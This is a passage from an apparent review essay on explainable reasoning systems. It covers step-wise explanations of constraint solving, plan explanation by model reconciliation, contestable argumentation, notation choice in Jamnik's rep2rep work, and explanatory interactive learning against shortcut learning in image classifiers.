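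They compared this with an earlier method that builds the explanation step by step. On Sudokus and factory schedules with no solution, the quickest version was about 100 times faster, and every version was at least 10 times faster. The price was larger steps, as these averages for 100 unsolvable Sudokus show:

| Method | Constraints in the hardest step | Steps in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier step-by-step method | 1.2 | 37 |
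| From the proof, quickest version | 7.5 | 86 |
| From the proof, with shortened reasons | 3.4 | 63 |

With shortened reasons, more than half of the explanations needed only one constraint per step, but a few were much harder, which the averages don't show. On the factory schedules, shortening the reasons reduced every step to one constraint, as in the earlier method.

Bleukx and colleagues also used 102 small models, most of the kind found in textbooks and software examples, into which they had put errors such as a number that was off by one. The earlier method ran out of time or memory on 29 of these. A ward manager would want an explanation when a model contains such an error, but the experiment measured only how fast the program produced explanations and how long they were, so it is unknown whether they would help anyone find the error.

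### Learning which steps people prefer

In all these results, small steps count as good steps. Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, give a Sudoku counterexample in which two steps explain why the same cell must contain a 6. One uses four filled cells and three rules, and the other uses eight filled cells and one rule. The first is smaller, but they consider the second easier to understand because the reader only has to find the missing number in one part of the grid.

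They therefore let the user set the costs. The program shows her two steps and asks which she prefers. It describes each step by a list of counts $\phi$, such as the number of row rules and the number of filled cells, and gives each count a weight $w$. After each choice it updates the weights:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\,(\phi_{\text{rejected}} - \phi_{\text{chosen}}),$$

where $\eta$ sets how far one answer moves them. Suppose the only counts are rules and cells, and she chooses the step with one rule and eight cells. The difference is $(3-1,\ 4-8) = (2, -4)$, so rules become more expensive and cells cheaper. The weight for cells moves twice as far only because steps contain more cells than rules. To correct for this, the program first divides each count by the larger of the two values on offer, which gives about $(0.67, -0.5)$.

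Their method, MACHOP, also avoids asking users to compare two steps when one is at least as good as the other on every criterion, because the answer would add little information. It favours comparisons on criteria that seem important or that it has rarely tested. With simulated users who gave a wrong answer 10% of the time, the gap between the learned steps and the ideal ones was about 80% smaller with MACHOP than with an older method, Choice Perceptron.

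Foschini and colleagues then tested both methods on 30 people. Each participant answered up to 50 questions per method and then compared the learned steps with the smallest steps on a new Sudoku. After 10 questions, participants chose the smallest step in 52% of comparisons and MACHOP's in 25%, and had no preference in the rest. After 30 questions, they chose MACHOP's step in 70.7% of comparisons and Choice Perceptron's in 44.8%, each against the smallest step. Another 20 questions made little difference to MACHOP's result. The program took between 1.4 and 3 seconds on average to produce a question, but the session lasted 45 to 90 minutes.

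This is the best evidence that step-wise explanations can suit their readers, and it suggests that step size is a poor measure of clarity. However, the smallest steps work better for a person who answers only a few questions, and few professionals would answer thirty before looking at a rota. The participants also only had to say which step they liked, not find a wrong constraint or decide whether to accept a solution, so we can't tell from their ratings whether a step helps people check a solution or merely feels easy.

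### Explanations of plans

A planner is a solver whose answer is a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Suppose a hospital robot carries blood samples to the laboratory by the service lift in 8 minutes. A nurse asks why it used the lift and not the ramp. This is a contrastive question, and the ramp is the foil.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes how to answer a question about a plan by planning again. The program adds the nurse's suggestion, "use the ramp", to the task as a restriction and finds the best plan that satisfies it. If that plan takes 12 minutes, she can see that her alternative takes 4 minutes longer than the original plan. She can then add another restriction and compare again.

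If the first plan was the best possible, no restriction can improve on it, because every plan that obeys the restriction was already available. But planners for large problems often produce plans that are good but not optimal, and the user's question may then lead to a better one. The user may also still believe at the end that her own plan is better than any the planner can offer, perhaps because she has information that the planner lacks. The restrictions apply only to the current task, so one that produces a satisfactory route today may not do so when the robot starts from a different ward.

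The nurse learns from planning again that her alternative is worse, but she may not learn what she was wrong about. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan, Kambhampati and colleagues (2017) start from the idea that people find a plan puzzling because their model of the task differs from the system's. A model here describes the available actions, what they cost and when they are possible. The system explains its plan by correcting the person's model, and it searches for the smallest correction that makes the plan look optimal to her.

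*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) gives a formal definition. Let $C(\pi, M)$ be the cost of plan $\pi$ in model $M$, and $C^*_M$ the cost of the best plan in that model. The robot's plan $\pi^*$ is optimal in its own model but may not be in $M_h$, the person's model. An explanation is an update that turns $M_h$ into a model $M'_h$ for which

$$C(\pi^*, M'_h) = C^*_{M'_h}.$$

Suppose the nurse does not know that the main lift is out of service, and also underestimates how long the ramp takes:

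| Route | Robot's model | Nurse's model | Nurse's model after one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service lift | 8 minutes | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Main lift | closed | 5 minutes | closed |
| Ramp | 12 minutes | 9 minutes | 9 minutes |

In her model the main lift is best, so the robot seems to be wasting time. Telling her that the main lift is closed is enough to show her that the robot's plan is best. She still has the wrong time for the ramp, but even 9 minutes is longer than 8. Correcting only the ramp time wouldn't help, since the main lift would still look faster. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), the original method finds such corrections by searching through the models between the person's and the system's until it reaches one in which the plan is optimal.

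This selects a single relevant cause, much as people do when they explain to each other. It rests on two strong assumptions, which *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) states: the system's model is correct, and the system has access to an approximation of the person's model. A hospital robot, for example, cannot directly find out what a nurse believes about the lifts. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) reviews later versions that relax the second assumption by finding one explanation that works for several models the nurse might have.

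The assumption that the system is right is more worrying for trust. If an engineer repaired the main lift this morning and nobody updated the robot, the same procedure would replace the nurse's true belief with a false one and make a poor plan look optimal. She would be better off if she could correct the robot instead. The restriction method is more compatible with this because it doesn't assume that her objection comes from ignorance.

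A 2018 report, also entitled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, describes experiments that tested model reconciliation with people, using maps to show the planning problem. Participants understood the explanations and believed them necessary to explain plans. Some participants who had to write explanations themselves also compared the plan's cost with that of the alternatives, which suggests that model reconciliation and comparison with alternatives should be used together. The report leaves the effect on trust, especially over long-term work with a robot, to future research.

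### Arguments that a user can contest

A nurse who knows that the lift is working needs a way to tell the system and see its conclusion change. Formal argumentation offers a way to do this by representing a line of reasoning as a graph, in which each point is an argument and each arrow shows one argument attacking another. An argument is accepted if nothing attacks it or if every argument that attacks it has been rejected, and it is rejected if an accepted argument attacks it.

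Suppose a program assesses a mole with two arguments:

- A: The mole is harmless, because its border is regular.
- B: The border is no reassurance, because the mole has changed shape since last year.

B attacks A, and nothing attacks B. The program accepts B and rejects A, so it does not conclude that the mole is harmless. The doctor looks at the two photographs and adds an objection:

- C: The photographs come from different angles, so they can't show a change of shape.

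C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so the program accepts C, rejects B and now accepts A. The graph shows why the conclusion changed. The doctor could not enter such an objection into a network that maps pixels directly to a diagnosis.

Francesca Toni's group at Imperial College London has combined this kind of reasoning with language models. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) use a language model to construct the graph of arguments and a formal procedure to work out the conclusion from it. They compared the system with other techniques at judging whether claims are true, and proved that it has certain formal properties of contestability.

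The graph faithfully explains how the formal procedure reached its conclusion, but not why the language model produced those arguments and left out others. The small example also shows a risk of contestability. The program accepted C because nothing attacked it, without checking the angles of the photographs, so a mistaken doctor could have overturned a correct warning just as easily. Proofs about contestability show that objections have the right effect on the conclusion, but experiments are needed to find out whether people raise good objections.

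### Language models between the user and the solver

Most people who need a rota can't write formal constraints. Bogaerts and colleagues' puzzle program translated English clues into logic, but it needed a grammar built for such puzzles and sometimes a person to correct its vocabulary. Language models can translate a much wider range of requests.

*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) studies a setup in which a language model writes a program that states a problem, such as finding a time for a meeting, and a solver or interpreter runs the program to find the answer. The model doesn't need to solve the problem itself, so the study labels passages of its written reasoning to see where it starts working out the solution anyway, for instance by concluding that no solution exists. These labels don't show whether the written reasoning matches the model's internal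 process.

*CP-Model-Zoo* (Crespin, 2025) takes a more cautious approach. It uses a plain description of a problem to find the closest match in a database of expert-written models, because Crespin thought that systems could not yet generate models of that quality from such a description. He reports excellent accuracy, but the descriptions were simulated to represent users with different levels of expertise. Real users may leave out the requirement that distinguishes their problem from the nearest one in the database.

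Some requirements cannot be translated into logic. For example, a hospital may want a letter that mentions a patient's new drug, if she has one, and is "reassuring in tone". *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) presents Logitext, a system in which a logical solver decides which true-or-false conditions should hold, and a language model then tries to write text that meets both those conditions and the requirements left in plain English. The solver guarantees only the logical part, so a reader of the letter still has to rely on the language model for the reassuring tone.

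A language model also translates in the other direction when it reports the solver's result to the user. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, point out that a certificate proves the solver's verdict about a formula but not that the language model describes the verdict accurately, which earlier systems assumed without measuring. The same problem would arise in a step-wise explanation if a language model reworded the steps. For example, the model could present a valid deduction from "at least two nurses" to the ward manager as a claim about "at most two". Fixed sentence templates, filled in directly from the solver's output, avoid this risk but produce stiffer prose.

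## Proofs and representations suited to the reader

A chain of small, valid steps can still be hard to follow in the wrong notation. Long division is tedious with Arabic numerals and far worse with Roman ones, although both represent the same numbers. Jamnik asks for intuitiveness, which partly means that a program should present its reasoning in a form that suits the reader. She has worked on this since the 1990s, when she built a program that proves theorems of arithmetic with diagrams.

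### Proofs in pictures and in prose

Jamnik, Alan Bundy and Ian Green described that program, DIAMOND, in *On automating diagrammatic proofs of arithmetic arguments* (1999). A typical theorem is that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$. For $n = 4$, a person can see this by cutting a four-by-four square of dots into L-shapes. Here a number replaces each dot and gives the size of the L-shape it belongs to:

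```
1 3 5 7
3 3 5 7
5 5 5 7
7 7 7 7
```

The L-shapes contain 1, 3, 5 and 7 dots, and together they fill the square of 16 dots. DIAMOND's user makes such cuts for a few squares, and the program works out a general procedure that cuts an L-shape of $2n-1$ dots from a square of side $n$, then repeats this on the smaller square that remains. The procedure needs a proof that it works for every $n$, because a pattern in the first few cases can fail later. For example, if you mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, one to five points divide the disc into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give at most 31.

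DIAMOND shows that a program can reason with the same cuts a person would make. Jamnik and her co-authors thought people see the truth of such proofs more easily than the truth of algebraic ones. This is plausible for the odd numbers, but only a test with readers could confirm it.

Mohan Ganesalingam and the mathematician Timothy Gowers tried to suit the reader with prose instead of pictures. Their *A Fully Automatic Theorem Prover with Human-Style Output* (2017) describes a program that solves elementary problems, mostly about sets of points with distances between them, and writes up its solutions in ordinary mathematical English. They restricted the prover to the kinds of step a mathematician would take, so the write-up can follow the program's actual reasoning and is, in that sense, a faithful explanation. It is also much easier to read than most machine-checked proofs.

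Gowers tested the write-ups on readers of his blog. He posted five problems, each with three solutions: one by the program, one by an undergraduate and one by a doctoral student. At first he asked only for comments on the writing. Later he revealed that a program had written some of the solutions and asked readers to identify those. Many readers chose a student's text instead. The test shows that the program can imitate the style of human proofs, but a proof that passes for a student's can still be hard to understand. Gowers did not test whether readers understood the program's proofs better than other proofs, or whether they would have noticed a mistake in one.

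### One problem in four notations

Both programs have a fixed style, which will suit some readers and problems better than others. In a later project, rep2rep, Jamnik's group studied how a program could choose the notation. *How to (Re)represent it?* by Raggi, Stapleton and colleagues describes a framework for this choice and illustrates it with a problem about a medical test.

Suppose 4% of a population has a disease. A test gives the right result for 95% of the people who have the disease and for 90% of those who don't. If someone tests positive, how likely is she to have it?

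This statement in plain English is the first notation. The second is the algebra of probability. Write $D$ for having the disease and $T$ for a positive test. Bayes's theorem then gives

$$P(D \mid T) = \frac{P(T \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(T \mid D)\,P(D) + P(T \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.04}{0.95 \times 0.04 + 0.10 \times 0.96} \approx 0.28.$$

The third notation is a drawing. A square with sides of length 1 represents the whole population, and a vertical strip of width 0.04 represents the people who are ill. Shading covers 95% of the strip's height, for the ill people who test positive, and 10% of the height of the rest of the square, for the healthy people who test positive. The shaded areas are 0.038 and 0.096, and the answer is the first area divided by the sum of the two.

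The fourth is a table, which the solver completes from the figures in the problem:

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.038 | 0.096 | 0.134 |
| Negative | 0.002 | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Total | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1 |

The answer is the ill people's share of the top row, $0.038 / 0.134 \approx 0.28$.

These notations require different work from the reader. To use the algebra, she has to know Bayes's theorem or derive it. To use the square, she only has to know how to find the area of a rectangle, and she can also see that the answer is so low because there are so many healthy people that a tenth of them outnumber nearly all of the ill. The table involves only simple arithmetic, but she has to find an order to fill in the cells.

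### Whether a notation can express the problem

The framework compares notations using a description of each. An expert, whom Raggi and colleagues call an analyst, lists a notation's components, such as its symbols, types of expression, laws and the ways of applying those laws. The analyst also describes the problem and gives each of its components an *importance* between 0 and 1. In the medical problem, Bayes's theorem has high importance, and the figure 0.04 has less because changing it would change the answer but not the method.

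A *correspondence* $\langle a, b, s \rangle$ links a component $a$ of the original notation to its counterpart $b$ in another. The *strength* of the analogy, $s$, is again between 0 and 1. For example, an event in the algebra corresponds to a region in the square, and the law for adding the probabilities of mutually exclusive events corresponds to the law for adding the areas of separate regions.

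The *informational suitability* of a new notation is the sum of importance times strength over the correspondences $C$ that apply:

$$\text{suitability} = \sum_{\langle a,b,s\rangle \in C} \text{importance}(a) \times s.$$

Here is a small example with invented numbers, for moving the medical problem from algebra to the square:

| In the algebra | In the square | Importance | Strength | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
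| Event | Region | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Adding probabilities | Adding areas | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| The number 0.04 | A side of length 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The square scores 1.9. An Euler diagram, which uses circles to show which groups overlap but not how large they are, would have a counterpart only for events. With the same importance and strength for that row, it would score 0.9. The scores are meaningful only for comparing notations for the same problem.

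Adding up correspondences risks double counting. If an analyst entered two correspondences for the same law, the score would rise although the notation would be no more useful. The framework therefore calls for a set of correspondences that covers as much of the problem as possible with as little repetition as possible. In his dissertation *Automating representation change across domains for reasoning*, supervised by Jamnik, Stockdill (2022) proves that finding a cover with the least repetition is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large cases. His program, Robin, finds a good approximation instead.

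Stockdill also used Robin to recommend programming languages, a use the framework's designers hadn't had in mind. He described three algorithms in each of three languages and had Robin score every language for each description. In eight of the nine cases, Robin gave the highest score to the language the algorithm was already written in. This is partly because C programs contain many details about computer memory that have no counterpart in the other two languages. The method therefore tends to favour the notation in which a problem is already stated, even if that notation contains details the reader doesn't need.

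### How much effort a notation demands

A notation can express a problem and still be exhausting to use. Raggi and colleagues estimate this *cognitive cost* from nine properties, using provisional values from research on cognition.

Some of the properties concern how easily the reader takes in the symbols on the page. For example, a symbol that she recognises at once might have an effort score of 1, and one that she has to search for might have a score of 4. Other properties concern meaning. The score rises when a symbol stands for two concepts or when notations are mixed, as when the cells of a table contain arithmetic. The remaining properties mostly concern how many steps the solution has, how many options the reader faces along the way and how hard each kind of step is. Substituting one expression for another typically has a lower score than a calculation.

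The framework then adjusts these costs to the reader's expertise $u$, which runs from 0 for a complete novice to 1 for a complete expert. It replaces the importance of each component $x$ by

$$\text{importance}_u(x) = 1 - u\,(1 - \text{importance}(x)).$$

Suppose the algebra includes a law that is useless for the medical problem, with an importance of 0.2. Its adjusted importance is about 0.33 for an expert with $u = 5/6$ and about 0.87 for a novice with $u = 1/6$, close to the value of 1 for an essential law. The formula is based on the idea that novices can't tell which laws matter and have to try them all. The framework also counts taking in whole expressions as more effort for novices, but counts single symbols as about the same effort for everyone.

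The total cost of a described problem $q$ for a reader with expertise $u$ is

$$\text{cost}(q, u) = \sum_p c_p(u) \times \text{norm}_p(\text{cost}_p(q, u)),$$

where $p$ runs over the properties, $\text{norm}_p$ puts their costs on a common scale and $c_p(u)$ is the weight of each property for that reader. The calculation needs a known solution, because it counts the steps. It could therefore help a program present an answer it has already found, but it can't yet estimate the effort of solving a problem that nobody has solved.

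### Comparison with experts

Raggi and colleagues compared the framework's scores with the opinions of 11 analysts. All were doctoral students or academics who used mathematics daily, and they worked at Cambridge and Sussex, the universities where the framework was developed. The analysts first rated how sufficient each notation was for solving the medical problem, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Notation | Analysts' mean rating | Computed suitability |
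|---|---|---|
| Bayesian algebra | 6.0 | 17.4 |
| Areas | 4.8 | 11.4 |
| Table | 4.9 | 8.4 |
| Plain English | 3.5 | 6.9 |

The correlation was $r = 0.89$, where 1 would mean that the two columns rise exactly in step. Unrelated columns would produce a correlation at least this high about 5% of the time ($p = 0.053$, just above the usual limit of 0.05). With only four notations, a single unusual score can change the result a lot. The algebra's first place should also be given less weight, because the researchers computed the scores from a description of the problem in that same algebra. Stockdill's results with programming languages suggest that this gave it an advantage.

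The analysts also ranked the notations for explaining the solution to a 14-year-old, an 18-year-old about to enter university, and someone with a degree in science or engineering. These readers correspond to the framework's novice, average and expert profiles. The computed costs correlated strongly with the analysts' rankings for the expert ($r = 0.97$, $p = 0.01$) and average ($r = 0.94$, $p = 0.02$) profiles. For novices, the correlation was lower and not statistically significant ($r = 0.76$, $p = 0.1$).

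The analysts and the framework both ranked the square first for novices, but the framework ranked Bayesian algebra second, while the analysts ranked it last. Raggi and colleagues suggest that the analysts knew a 14-year-old would probably never have seen the algebra, whereas the framework does not account for familiarity. This is a serious gap because novices most need help choosing a notation.

The researchers set the importance values, strengths and cost parameters from their own expertise, and may have unintentionally chosen values that favoured the ranking they expected. The agreement therefore shows that someone who understands the framework can set it up to give sensible advice on one familiar problem. A harder test would fix the values in advance and apply them to problems the researchers had not seen.

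Stockdill examined which parts of the suitability score produced the agreement. He took an updated version of the program, removed importance, strength or both, and compared the results with the same 11 people's ratings:

| Version of the score | Correlation with mean ratings | Correlation with individual ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Importance and strength | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| Strength only | 0.95 | 0.43 |
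| Importance only | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Neither | 0.90 | 0.41 |

Only the full version's correlation with the mean ratings was statistically significant ($p = 0.029$), and Stockdill concluded that both factors are needed. But the version in the last row, which only counts the correspondences that apply, does almost as well. With a single problem and four notations, the differences are too small to show that the weights matter. Stockdill himself considers it viable for now to leave out importance, which analysts have to enter by hand.

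### Advice from teachers

Mathematics teachers have more practice than computer science analysts at choosing notations for 14-year-olds, so Stockdill surveyed secondary school teachers in New Zealand. They judged five notations: areas, Bayesian algebra, tables, Euler diagrams and probability trees, which show the possible events as branches. Nine teachers gave usable answers. For each problem, they rated each notation from 0 to 100, first without any pupil in mind, then for a weaker pupil who gets stuck after one or two steps, and finally for a stronger pupil who can combine ideas from different parts of mathematics.

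After a practice problem, the teachers judged two pairs of problems. In each pair, one problem was about birds or light bulbs, and the other had the same structure but used only letters and symbols. No teacher remarked on this. For the weaker pupil, the teachers preferred trees to Bayesian algebra in both story problems. For the stronger pupil, they preferred Bayesian algebra to Euler diagrams in both symbolic problems. Their advice thus changed with the pupil and the problem. The wording may also have affected it, because the symbols in a question could have led them to favour symbolic notation.

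The teachers often disagreed with each other. In half of the twelve combinations of problem and pupil, including those with no pupil in mind, statistical tests could not establish a preference for any notation. Interviews suggested possible reasons. None of the teachers had seen area diagrams before the study, and several said that New Zealand's exams encourage trees and tables, so their advice may partly reflect what their pupils would meet in an exam. Stockdill, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Examining experts' recommendations of representational systems for problem solving* that people need more training and support in choosing representations.

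Robin's scores did not correlate significantly with any teacher's. Stockdill nevertheless argued from plots of the data that the program's recommendations were in line with the teachers'. The statistics don't support this, though with only nine teachers they don't rule it out either. More fundamentally, the teachers disagreed with each other, so no program could have agreed with all of them. If one teacher recommends a tree and another a table, we can find out who is right by giving each to a different group of pupils and seeing which group solves more problems.

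Stockdill knew this and listed three criteria for success: recommendations like those of human experts, no redundant parts in the framework, and a measurable improvement in people's ability to solve problems. He left the third for future work. The studies with analysts and teachers therefore measured agreement with experts, and neither measured problem solving or trust. They also leave open whether a doctor who finds the shaded square easy to follow would check its figures more carefully or simply accept them, which is the doubtful step in the argument for intuitiveness.

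### From choosing a notation to producing it

Even after a perfect recommendation, someone still has to draw the diagram. *Representational Systems Theory* (Raggi, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) presents a theory that lets a program draw it. Equations, tables and drawings seem to have little in common, so a programmer would normally have to write a separate translator for every pair of notations. The theory describes them all in the same way, by recording how each expression is built from simpler ones. For example, "1 + 2" is built from "1", "+" and "2", and a pattern of three dots can be built by joining one dot to a pair of dots. The theory also records which expressions follow from which, and properties such as an expression's length.

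A *transfer schema* is a rule that connects how representations are built in two notations. One schema for arithmetic and dots is that if two separate dot patterns represent the numbers $n$ and $m$, then the pattern made by joining them represents $n + m$. In *structure transfer*, a program starts from the desired relation between the old representation and the new one, and uses such schemas to work backwards until it has built the new one.

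Raggi, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Oruga*, a paper they first presented at a workshop in 2022, apply the method to the equation $1 + 2 + 3 = 3(3+1)/2$. The program has to find a dot pattern that represents the whole equation. One of its schemas holds that a pattern represents an equation if it represents both sides, so the program looks for a single pattern that it can build in two ways. For the left side, it can join groups of one, two and three dots into a triangle. The right side is half of three times four, and this drawing shows why the same triangle represents it:

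```
● ○ ○ ○
● ● ○ ○
● ● ● ○
```

The rectangle has three rows of four dots. The black and white triangles are the same size, so each contains half of the 12 dots. With $n$ rows of $n + 1$ dots, the same drawing proves that the numbers from 1 to $n$ add up to $n(n+1)/2$. The program Oruga found the pattern for $n = 3$. As with DIAMOND's squares, the general theorem needs a further step.

A diagram can also make a new conclusion visible. *Structure Transfer* (Raggi, Stapleton and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two statements about sets, that $A$ is contained in $B$ and that $B$ shares no members with $C$. If $A$ is the patients who take a drug, $B$ is the patients with kidney disease and $C$ is the patients in a trial, the statements mean that everyone who takes the drug has kidney disease, and nobody with kidney disease is in the trial.

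To draw this, the program splits its goal into one part for each statement. It applies a schema for sets with no common members, which requires the circles for $B$ and $C$ to be apart, and a schema for containment, which requires the circle for $A$ to be inside the circle for $B$. These requirements fix the arrangement. The program then looks for a statement, beyond the original two, that a reader could take from the finished diagram. It finds that $A$ and $C$ have no members in common, so nobody who takes the drug is in the trial. A reader can see this in the circles without having to derive it, as they would with formulas.

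Structure transfer guarantees that the new representation has the required relation to the old one, provided that the schemas are true and the program completes the transformation. The schemas play the same role as the constraints in a solver, so a false schema can lead to a diagram that misrepresents the statement. If the program lacks the schemas to finish, it can return a partial result, such as a plan for a diagram with some circles missing, which a person may be able to complete.

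The method is still some way from being a tool a doctor could use. At each stage, several schemas may apply, and *Structure Transfer* gives no strategy for choosing between them. The 2022 theory allows a program to prefer representations that are easier to understand, but only if someone supplies a model of how hard each one is to understand. The existing model is least reliable for novices.

The guarantee also doesn't cover how the reader interprets the diagram. Raggi and colleagues originally included Euler diagrams in their study with the 11 analysts, but dropped them because many of the analysts thought that the sizes of the circles mattered. A doctor who made the same mistake with a correct diagram of her patients might conclude that few of those with kidney disease take the drug, when all of them might take it.

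## Benchmarks of learning from corrected explanations

Step-wise proofs and diagrams show a person how a program reasons. An expert who knows that a pattern is irrelevant also needs a way to make the program stop using it, and explanatory interactive learning is a method for doing this. Researchers have tested it mostly with simulated users, so the results are evidence about whether the programs are trustworthy, but not about whether people trust them.

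Correct labels often aren't enough to remove a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a model that learns to tell waterbirds from landbirds by the background. As long as waterbirds are on water, the model's answers are right, so nobody has a wrong label to correct. Researchers also call relying on a shortcut "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

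### How the loop works

Teso and Kersting proposed the method in 2018. It repeats five steps:

1. The program selects a case, often one about which the model is uncertain.
2. The model predicts a label.
3. An explanation program shows which parts of the case contributed most to the prediction.
4. The user checks the label and the explanation, and corrects them if necessary.
5. The program adds the corrections to the training data and trains the model again.

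The loop ends when the model is good enough or the user runs out of time. Without the explanations, the loop would be ordinary active learning, in which a program selects the cases that will improve the model most and a person labels them.

If the label and the explanation are both right, the user does nothing. If the label is wrong, she supplies the right one and doesn't have to correct the explanation. The new possibility is a right label with a wrong explanation, in which case she marks the highlighted parts that she considers irrelevant. Teso and Kersting warn that a model's explanations can be arbitrarily bad early in training and may distract the user, so they suggest showing explanations only after a few rounds.

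### Two ways to use a correction

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) tests such corrections by adding a simple shortcut to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Every image has a small grey patch in a random corner. In the training images, the patch's shade is $255 - 25y$, where $y$ is the digit, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Every 7 has a patch of shade 80, and every 3 has a patch of shade 180. In the test images, the shades are random. A network that has learned to rely on the patch may classify a 7 as a 3 if its patch happens to have shade 180.

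Suppose a network correctly labels a training image of a 7, but the explanation highlights the corner, and the user marks the corner as irrelevant. Teso and Kersting's program, CAIPI, then adds altered copies of the image to the training data. The copies might have corner patches of shade 15, 130 and 230, but all have the label 7. A network that relies only on the patch will get these *counterexamples* wrong, so training shifts it towards using the digit's shape.

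The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If two copies that differ only in the shade of the patch must receive the same score, the patch's weight must be zero, because the difference between their scores is that weight times the difference in shade. Counterexamples push the weight towards zero but don't force it to be exactly zero.

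Ross and colleagues' method leaves the images alone and changes the loss function instead. Let $A_{nd}$ be 1 if the user has marked input $d$ of image $n$ as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The network's training then minimises

$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\right)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2.$$

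The first term is the usual loss for wrong answers, where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability that the network gives to digit $k$ for image $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the right digit and 0 for the others. The second term penalises wrong reasons. Its derivative measures how much the network's output would change if pixel $x_{nd}$ became slightly brighter, and multiplying by $A_{nd}$ restricts the penalty to the pixels the user has marked. The third term keeps the weights $\theta$ small, a common precaution against memorising the training data. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the importance of the last two terms.

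In a small example, the patch is a single input to a logistic model that chooses between two digits. If the patch has weight $w$ and the model gives the right digit a probability of $p$, the derivative is $w(1-2p)$. With $w = 2$ and $p = 0.9$, it is $-1.6$, and its square is 2.56. The loss for the answer is $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.11$, and with $\lambda_1 = 0.04$ the penalty is about 0.10. If training reduces $w$ to 0.1 and the shape of the digit keeps $p$ at 0.9, the penalty falls to about 0.0003, which nearly halves the total loss.

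This example follows Ross and colleagues' advice to choose $\lambda_1$ so that the answer and reason terms are similar in size. Developers usually choose such constants by measuring accuracy on images they have set aside, but that doesn't work if those images contain the same shortcut. If $\lambda_1$ is far too large, the network stops learning the digits and does no better than guessing.

Ross and colleagues penalise sensitivity to irrelevant inputs rather than reward sensitivity to relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how sensitive a model should be to a relevant pixel. Their penalty requires a differentiable model, such as a neural network, whereas counterexamples work with any model. But making counterexamples requires deciding how to alter the irrelevant part of the input, which is easy for a grey patch and harder for the lighting in a photograph.

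The penalty also needs a fast explanation method, since it uses an explanation of every marked image throughout training. Computing derivatives took 0.000045 seconds per digit on a laptop. LIME, the method CAIPI uses, took 1.54 seconds because it alters the image many times and fits a simple formula to the resulting outputs. Explaining 60,000 images once would take about 3 seconds with derivatives and about 26 hours with LIME.

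### Accuracy on decoy images

Ross and colleagues' network correctly classified 99.6% of the training images with patches but only 55% of the test images. The same network scored 96% when trained and tested on digits without patches, and adding the penalty raised the test accuracy of the network trained with patches to that level.

Other researchers have since used these digits and a similar set made from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, reported results for the clothing, and Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six methods on both sets. The table gives accuracy on test images with random patches, except for the column without patches:

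| Images and year of study | No patches | Patches, no correction | Counterexamples | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2017 | 96% | 55% | | about 96% |
| Clothing, 2020 | | 48% | 85% | 85% |
| Digits, 2022 | 98.8% | 78.9% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| Clothing, 2022 | 89.1% | 58.3% | 87.7% | 89.4% |

Both methods undo nearly all the damage caused by the patch, so the size of the improvement depends on how badly the patch misled the network. Friedrich and colleagues used a convolutional network, a type designed for images. Without correction, it did better on the digits than the simpler network used in 2017.

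In the 2020 experiment, one counterexample per training image raised accuracy from 48% to 82%, three raised it to 85%, and five made no further difference. The penalty can work with fewer corrections. In another test, Ross and colleagues used small coloured images that a network could classify by either of two rules, and the network always learned the same one. Penalising the network for using that rule's pixels made it switch to the other rule. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 50 if every training batch included some of them. Friedrich and colleagues found that the penalty needed a few dozen corrections to overcome the effect of the patches, while counterexamples needed considerably more.

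A correction can help only if the model can learn from it. Teso and Kersting tested CAIPI on similar coloured images with two versions of a linear classifier. Counterexamples had little effect on the version that spreads its weight over many inputs, but clearly moved the version that favours a few inputs towards the intended rule.

Ross and colleagues also had a method for cases in which nobody can say which inputs are irrelevant. It trains a network, marks the inputs that network is most sensitive to, and trains another network that has to avoid them. After several rounds, an expert can compare the resulting models and choose the one that relies on the most appropriate inputs. On the decoy digits, the second network already matched the accuracy of the network trained without patches. But in some later rounds the networks began to use the patches again, so the expert still has to choose carefully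 among the models.

### Diseased leaves on a tell-tale gel

Researchers planted the shortcuts in the decoy sets, but Schramowski and colleagues found one by accident in a real scientific dataset. The dataset contained 2,410 images of discs cut from sugar beet leaves, some healthy and some infected with the fungus that causes Cercospora leaf spot. The camera recorded many wavelengths, including some invisible to people. Only about half of the infected discs had visible spots, yet a network distinguished healthy from infected discs with 99% accuracy, which seemed implausibly high.

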